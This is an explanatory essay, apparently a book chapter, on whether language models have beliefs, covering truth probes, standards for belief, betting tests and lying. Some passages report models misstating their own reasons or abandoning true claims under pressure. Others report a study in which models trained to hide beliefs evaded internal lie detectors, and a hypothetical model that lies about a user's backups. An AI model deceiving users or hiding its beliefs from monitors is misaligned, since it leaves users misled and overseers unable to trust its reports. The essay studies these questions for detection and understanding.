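| Sentence | In fact | Activity | Sum | Probe's output |
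|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | true | 3, 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| The sun orbits the earth | false | 1, 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | false | 4, 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | true | 2, 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The probe classifies the first two sentences correctly and the others incorrectly. Adding "doesn't" raises both numbers by 1, and the subtraction cancels this out. So the probe measures something that correlates with truth only in sentences without negation.

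No other weights would work for all four sentences. The two true sentences have the same average activity as the two false ones, (2.5, 2.5). Any weighted sum gives the same result for both averages, so it can't be higher for both true sentences than for both false ones.

### Two early methods and how they failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained and tested probes on 6,084 statements about six topics. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. The probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than a weighted sum. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, an early language model from Meta. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

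Azaria and Mitchell's data contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some. They tested probes that had learned from the other topics, and then gave new probes extra training. For the negated facts, the extra training included the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies. The ranges cover three layers:

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
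|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of 37% suggests that the probes often responded to the sentence as if the negation weren't there, much like the invented probe.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives these the numbers p₊ and p₋, training tries to minimise

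> (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first part is small if the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. The loss therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values, even if the model represents nothing like certainty.

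Burns and colleagues often reached an accuracy above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. But a probe could also reduce the loss to zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting the recorded numbers to remove the average difference between the two groups. When Levinstein and Herrmann used the method on simple facts and their negations, the adjustment didn't work. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to the sentences without a negation and 0.04 to those with one. Its accuracy across training runs was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score for this method.

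Levinstein and Herrmann admit that a better adjustment might fix this, but they also raise a more general objection. Training a probe with labels requires sentences that we can label confidently. Among those sentences, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to check online, or the ones that are widely believed. Dropping the labels doesn't help, because the probability that a sentence is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also adds up to 1.

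*Still No Lie Detector* shows only that two methods failed on one model, and later probes have done better with negation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear method that Lennart Bürger and colleagues published in 2024. The method correctly classified 94% of a test set of clear truths and lies, using one of the middle layers of a small model, Llama-3-8B. Bürger's team found two directions in the model's activity. One separates true from false sentences in general, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation, like the weights in the invented example. A probe trained only on sentences without negations can't distinguish the two directions.

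### Can a next-word predictor track the truth?

Some critics think language models have no truth judgements for a probe to find. In 2022 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, so it doesn't really know or believe anything. Saying that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda would likewise be figurative.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument despite their negative results. They say its proponents confuse what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring, yet humans track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better if it kept track of which chemical claims were true. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical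 question.

This reply seems right, but it only shows that beliefs are possible. Training also favors tracking something other than truth. Someone predicting the next sentence of a horoscope needs to know what astrologers say, and it hardly matters whether it's true. A model trained on all kinds of writing may therefore have states that track what the writer of a text would accept, and these would match the truth whenever the writer was well informed.

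### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a state must be like for us to call it a belief. They propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

True beliefs should help explain why the model does so well, so accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about questions where we would expect the model to have them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a system trained on much of the internet. A state can also easily be accurate without being a belief. One that tracked whether a claim was easy to verify would pass, because a test set can't include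 claims like "Humans have free will", for which nobody can say what the right answer is.

A probe's answers are coherent if they are logically consistent with each other. If it gives a high probability to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to "Paris is not in France". It should give the same answer for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and its answers should also be consistent for sentences joined by "and". We can test some of these requirements without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a state that marked what was true in some imaginary world, rather than the real one, could also be perfectly coherent.

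Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work for every subject. If the same direction meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about plants, we couldn't use it to find out what the model thinks about something new. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is there for our convenience. They would grant that a model had beliefs in some sense even if it tracked truth in a piecemeal way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different directions for positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence that models do work like this. Something that isn't a belief can also be uniform. For example, the word "not" might leave the same trace whatever a sentence is about.

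The use requirement is that the model relies on the state, in a role suited to belief, when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and changing the model's activity along the direction they had found. If the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" then change in the expected way, the model was probably using that activity. But a state that controls those two words might represent only which word comes next.

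### Why use matters most for content

Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. When the uncle says a price will rise, it falls, so the investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but nobody would call them the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. A truth probe could be like the investor. It is trained to match the labels, and it may do this by using the model's activity in a way that the model itself doesn't.

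So an accurate and coherent probe may have found only a decodable difference. The list of moves in an Othello game contains such differences too. If the model also uses the difference, a theory of content has something to explain. We can ask what the state carrying the difference causes, and which of its effects in training helped to preserve it. We can also make sense of error, because the model can do worse when it uses a state that is wrong.

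It is hard to say what using a belief would look like, though. Changing a model's code for plurals should have a simple effect on the next word, but changing a belief has no simple effect of that kind. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest speaker and a liar both do better with more true beliefs, but they say very different things. If the only effect we measure is that the model answers "False", we can't tell whether the state is about truth or about what a human rater would accept.

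Even a state that met all four standards might be only half of a belief. A truth probe might find something like the belief box, since it distinguishes sentences the model accepts from those it rejects. But it doesn't explain why the model's states are about Tripoli when the model processes "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probe's accuracy doesn't settle this either. In the relabelling argument, every true sentence stayed true on all six readings, so a mark that matches the truth on one reading matches it on the others.

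### Testing models against the standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer of the model adds to, and attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.

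On accuracy, they found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. To test use, they changed the models' activity along the directions that the probes had found, which reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Coherence was only moderate across the models. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose outputs should match how often the sentences are true, and by testing probes on data from a different source. On uniformity, training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Individual attention heads gave particularly encouraging results.

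Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays certain basic roles. They think that if one of those accounts is correct, language models can have propositional attitudes. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could accept all their results and still reject the conclusion.

A probe trained on many subjects will favour a direction that works for all of them, if there is one. The uniformity result shows that such a direction exists, but the model might rely on it for some subjects and not others. To find out, we would have to steer the model along that direction in each subject.

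In the most interesting test of use, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when a model takes back an answer it has just given, rather than how it uses the words "true" and "false". Probes showed that models tended to keep answers they internally registered as correct and take back those they registered as incorrect, even where this didn't match the facts. Steering the models' internal activity towards "correct" made them take back fewer answers, and steering it towards "incorrect" made them take back many more. Steering towards "incorrect" also made them more likely to produce further information, such as a person's birthplace, before taking the answer back. This is closer to what we would expect from a belief, since someone who comes to doubt her answer will often check it. The study measured only an effect within conversation, so it leaves open whether the same state would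 guide the model in other kinds of task.

Coherence remains the weak point. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' internal representations, and notes that nobody explicitly trains the models to keep their probabilities consistent. It suggests treating coherence as a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein do. People aren't perfectly coherent either, and we still credit them with beliefs. But some failures are worse than others. Someone who misjudges the probability of two events happening together has a mistaken belief, but if she gave the same answer to a sentence and its negation, we would be unsure what she believed.

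### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which researchers would build systems that record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. This is much more ambitious than a truth probe, and he describes it as a long-term project.

To find out what a system judges to be true, we would need to know which whole propositions it represents and what attitude it takes to each one. A log of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We would need the attitude as well because a system may represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group when it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

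Truth probes give us only a small part of such a log. They cover only the sentences we choose, and they don't easily separate believing from supposing. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that truth directions are sensitive to context, which it tests by changing the premise before a sentence. If a text begins with a false premise, a high output for a sentence that follows from it might mean that the model has come to believe the conclusion, or only that it has worked out what would follow. Chalmers also distinguishes active judgements, which would be encoded in a network's activity, from lasting beliefs, which would be encoded in its weights. A truth probe reads activity, so at most it finds a judgement that the model makes while processing a sentence.

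Chalmers connects the project with the philosophy of radical interpretation. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had posed a harder version of the problem, in which we know only how the person behaves. Our position with an AI system is close to the one Lewis imagined, because we can record every number in the network.

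We still need a theory of content to get from the numbers to beliefs. Chalmers considers psychosemantics, the attempt to say what gives inner states their content, as one source of methods. If Fodor's theory were right, we would look for the causes of a state and ask which of them depend on which. Under teleosemantics, we would study the network's training history instead. We could get different logs of the same network depending on which theory we used.

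Chalmers tries to avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion he calls generalized propositional attitudes. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This makes it easier to start a log, but a reader would learn less from an entry recording that the system "believes" something, because a thermostat's log could contain the same entry.

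### Does interpretation need behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that this kind of research usually starts by finding a candidate state inside a model. Researchers then check the state against a list of features that beliefs are supposed to have, and call it a belief if it has them. Friedman and Duede argue that these methods are too fragile because they don't rule out other explanations.

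One problem is that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for, as they did when they trained Othello probes for "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours". A more serious problem is that much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list could also fit acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the whole trial on that basis, without believing it. What she accepts affects what she does, has to be reasonably consistent, and can concern any subject. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer would stop treating her client as innocent if her own property were at risk.

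To detect this difference, we have to vary the circumstances. Friedman and Duede treat a language model as a participant in conversations, and suggest varying its training, standing instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation remains available to it. In a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight. It makes more sense to watch birds fly first, and then ask what feathers contribute.

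The comparison is a little unfair to probes, because a researcher can record a model's activity while changing the stakes. If a truth direction responded to new evidence but not to changes in the stakes, that would be a reason to call the state a belief. Friedman and Duede say only that internal methods can't be the main part of the account, not that they are worthless. Their objection is strongest against studies that use only a fixed list of labelled sentences.

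Role-play provides a test of this kind, since an actor also accepts things that she doesn't believe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer as characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses and tested whether eight existing probes would flag the false answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same instructions. Some probes may therefore be responding to the role, or to something else that usually goes with lying, but this doesn't show that the models have no other state that tracks the truth.

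Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for cases where we have good evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it says. He trained 13 models to have a hidden belief and checked for it in the reasoning each model wrote before answering. When he instructed ordinary models to lie, all four of his lie detectors worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. A belief that never appeared in a model's written reasoning might have gone undetected by all four, but it would also have been harder to show that the model had it.

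## Comparing what language models say with what they choose

Researchers use probes to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity, but we often say that something has a belief without looking inside it. Suppose a hospital robot has to fetch a patient's pills. It left them in the second drawer yesterday, but somebody has since moved them. The robot rolls to the second drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has taken the pills. We would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were in that drawer. The example is adapted from Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, which argues that a belief does not require any particular kind of inner state.

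### Belief without an inner sentence

Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We work out what the robot ought to believe, given what it has been able to detect, and what it ought to want, given its job. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. We could also predict its movements from its circuits or its design, but that would usually be much harder. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs.

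Davidson and Lewis imagined interpreters who start out knowing neither what a person believes nor what his words mean. If a man says "It's raining" in bright sunshine, he may have a false belief, or he may mean something else by "raining". We can't tell what he means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson proposed working out both together, by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Lewis used similar principles, including one that a person's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. On these theories, a system must be rational to some degree to have beliefs at all, so one that answered chaotically enough would have no beliefs, rather than irrational ones.

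Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever in the brain produces those dispositions. Similarly, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and feel revolted at the sight of them.

To avoid having to decide whether an AI system has feelings, Schwitzgebel defines "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

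1. It consistently gives that answer, or an equivalent one, when someone asks.
2. It often relies on the claim when writing about something else to which it is relevant.
3. It rarely denies the claim or professes not to know.
4. When the claim and its other beliefs* have an obvious consequence that matters to what it is writing, it commonly draws that consequence.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

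Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and changed its answer to cobalt. But he thought the models were already very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

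Chalmers uses a similar concept, the "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*, whether or not it really does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes a little further. It argues that our everyday habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think they have them, if we understand these states in an undemanding way, but it recommends more caution about consciousness.

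Views like these may seem to count too many things as believers. Schwitzgebel points out that on a purely behavioural version, even a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who believed this. He replies that we care what people believe because we care what they do, feel and infer. If some of our friends had different machinery inside but were otherwise like the rest of us, we would want one word for what we all had in common, and "belief" would do. This is a good argument about which concept of belief is useful. Whether that concept is useful for language models depends on how regular their behaviour is, which researchers can test.

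### A stated probability and a bet

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 20% chance of having kidney disease. In a new conversation, we offer it a bet. It gains 2 points if the patient has the disease, loses 1 point if not, and gets nothing if it declines. If the probability of disease is *p*, accepting is worth on average

> 2*p* − (1 − *p*)

At 20%, accepting is worth 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 points, so the model should decline. If the gain is *r* points, accepting is worth *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1).

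| Gain if the patient is ill | Probability above which to accept | Average result at 20% | Choice that fits 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | −0.4 | decline |
| 9 points | 10% | +1.0 | accept |

If the model accepts the first bet, it may be acting on a higher probability than the one it stated. Or it may be risk-seeking, have misread the bet, or have given an answer that it wouldn't repeat. If it accepts the first bet and declines the second, no single probability can explain both choices for a model that only maximizes its average score, because the first choice requires a probability above 33.3% and the second requires one below 10%.

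We usually don't know what a model cares about, if anything, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that don't require us to know. The first is whether the model's decisions carry information about the outcome that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of disease and recommends screening half of them. If 15 of that half turn out to be ill, and only 5 of the others, the model must have used information about the disease that it didn't report. The second test is whether the model's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

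Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnosis tasks in four medical settings. The models' stated probabilities left out information that affected their decisions, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many different questions. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

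Each case came with sixteen questions. Three asked how likely something was, in different formats, and one asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were in three groups of four. The first group offered bets like the ones above, the second told the model to act if the probability was above a certain level, and the third told it how bad each kind of mistake would be. These three groups matched, so a model that chose only by the average result should have made the same choice in all three.

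Smolin and Wilder treated the model's degree of belief about each case as an unknown number between 0 and 1. They assumed that the higher the number, the more likely the model was to screen the patient or accept the bet. They estimated the number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored each set of predictions by how often it put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores for highly capable models were between about 0.8 and 0.95. For the best of these models, the improvement over guessing from a single stated probability was over 90% of the improvement from all the other answers combined.

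Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another version. Their choices still tended to follow the inferred number. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities.

A spreadsheet could pass the kidney test perfectly by calculating a risk score from a patient's age and medical history and comparing it with each threshold, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. Someone who agrees with Dennett could reply that the spreadsheet can do only one thing, whereas the models handle three unrelated subjects in ordinary English. For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could even fit their formula to two subjects and predict decisions in the third. This is impressive, but each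 task involves only a single decision about a yes-or-no question, and we expect a belief to affect much more than that.

### The reason a model gives for its choice

A model can also be wrong about why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Other versions used public policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning.

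For each model, they used its choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. Here is how the method would work with invented weights:

| Attribute | Drug A's advantage, in levels | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Adherence | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Safety | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Durability | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +1.5, so the formula predicts that the model will choose drug A, mainly because of its efficacy. If the model chooses A but says that adherence mattered most, its stated reason doesn't fit the formula, although its choice does.

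On 100 new problems for each subject, the formulas correctly predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't choosing which attribute to name at random.

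Some of the mismatches are easy to excuse because the top two contributions were close. The model and the formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where the contributions were furthest apart. But 61% is less impressive than it would be if all four attributes were always plausible answers. If the ratings are random, about a quarter of the problems have only one attribute in favour of each option. In those problems, a model that makes the predicted choice will match the formula by naming any attribute in favour of that choice.

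Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the main reason the model gave differed from the one the formula identified. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. So the formula was better at identifying what affected the choice, although the attribute the model named often affected it too.

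They conclude that the models have weak, local "superficial beliefs". But the weights look at least as much like preferences, since they measure how much efficacy affects the model's choices, not how effective the model believes the drug is. And a model's wrong account of its reasons doesn't show that it has no beliefs about the options, since people are often wrong about their reasons too.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) gives a closer human parallel to a model that says an event has a 20% chance but bets as if the chance were 50%. Someone may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent and still often act as if she thought otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that her judgement when she considers the question differs from her general dispositions, and that she is in between believing and not believing what she says.

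### Holding on to a claim under pressure

The last condition for belief* was stability in the absence of new evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with claims that most people would never seriously reconsider: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with the opposite claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model to change its answer without giving it any evidence about the claim, for instance by appealing to friendship or arguing that a model can't really know anything.

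They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five conversations for each claim. They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement. Every model gave way at least once. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and personal appeals were enough. Some of the newer models resisted those appeals but gave way to sceptical arguments about their own knowledge.

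Sokol and colleagues expected a core belief to survive even if the believer couldn't answer an argument against it. Most of us would presumably still believe that the Earth is round after losing a debate with a sceptic. But the researchers didn't test people, and they recorded only whether a model ever abandoned the belief, not how often. They also say in one place that they stopped a conversation once the model abandoned the belief, and in another that every conversation ran for 20 turns. This discrepancy matters because a model that soon returned to the truth would be more stable than one that didn't.

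A model may also have been pretending. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described how horizons and sunsets would work, which a novelist could do without believing any of it. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can pretend without saying so. It would help to ask the model to make a choice in the same conversation, such as planning the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still planned the route on a globe, it would be more plausible that only its words had changed.

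### Is answering a question an action?

In all these experiments, the model's choice is a line of text. The model recommends screening, but nobody screens the patient or pays out any points. A person who says she would accept a bet may back out when she has to put money down. We would normally learn more about her beliefs from this second decision, but a chatbot may never have to make one.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out beliefs. A person who could act only by sending text could still have beliefs and desires, and language models can bargain and cooperate in games played entirely in text. The case for beliefs and desires is stronger for agents that write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But the user sets such an agent's goals, many agents start each session without memory of the last, and their training may have given them competing tendencies.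 Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in wording can produce very different behaviour. One could reply that each conversation has its own believer. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a conversation develops something like its own opinion, but it also has a lot in common with other conversations with the same model.

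Another reply is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This may be true, but we can't use it to explain every inconsistency, because then no pattern of answers would count against the claim that the model has beliefs.

Role-play is a problem for bets as well as for truth probes. A model told to answer as a reckless gambler may accept every bet without expecting every patient to be ill. The polite assistant that users normally talk to may also be a character. This may not matter much to someone like Dennett, since we can predict a character's behaviour from its beliefs and desires too. It matters more to a developer, because a different prompt could produce a character that acts differently.

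It is also unclear whether inconsistency makes a model irrational, since showing the wrong time doesn't make a clock irrational. In 2024, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argued that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. They proposed measuring how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it gives to possible next words, such as words of assent. A model that states a 20% chance but bets as if the chance were 50% ought to correct this error if the norms apply to it. If they don't, the mismatch shows only that its stated probabilities are a poor guide to its bets. Davidson would probably say that a system has no beliefs if no such norms apply to it.

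### When is a false statement a lie?

Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe is false, usually to deceive someone. If a model wrongly tells a user that her backups are intact, it has lied only if it believed they weren't. Otherwise it has made a mistake, or perhaps produced a sentence that doesn't express any belief.

Tests of deception depend on this distinction. As Smolin and Wilder point out, MASK, a 2025 test of lying, assumes that models have beliefs that researchers can elicit and compare with what the models say. If the elicited answer doesn't express a belief, a different answer later is an inconsistency but not a lie. Smolin and Wilder's results support the assumption for the strongest models, at least for questions like the ones they asked. Such a test may need only belief*, since a user who loses her files because a system misled her is harmed whether or not the system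 is conscious.

But consistency doesn't prove honesty, because a model that was hiding a belief could state a false probability and choose its bets to match. To detect the lie, we would need a situation where acting on the false claim would hinder the model in a task. Suppose the model insists that the backups are intact, but when the user's disk fails and she asks for her files, it pieces them together from old emails without trying the backups. That would be better evidence of a lie than its answers to questions about probability.
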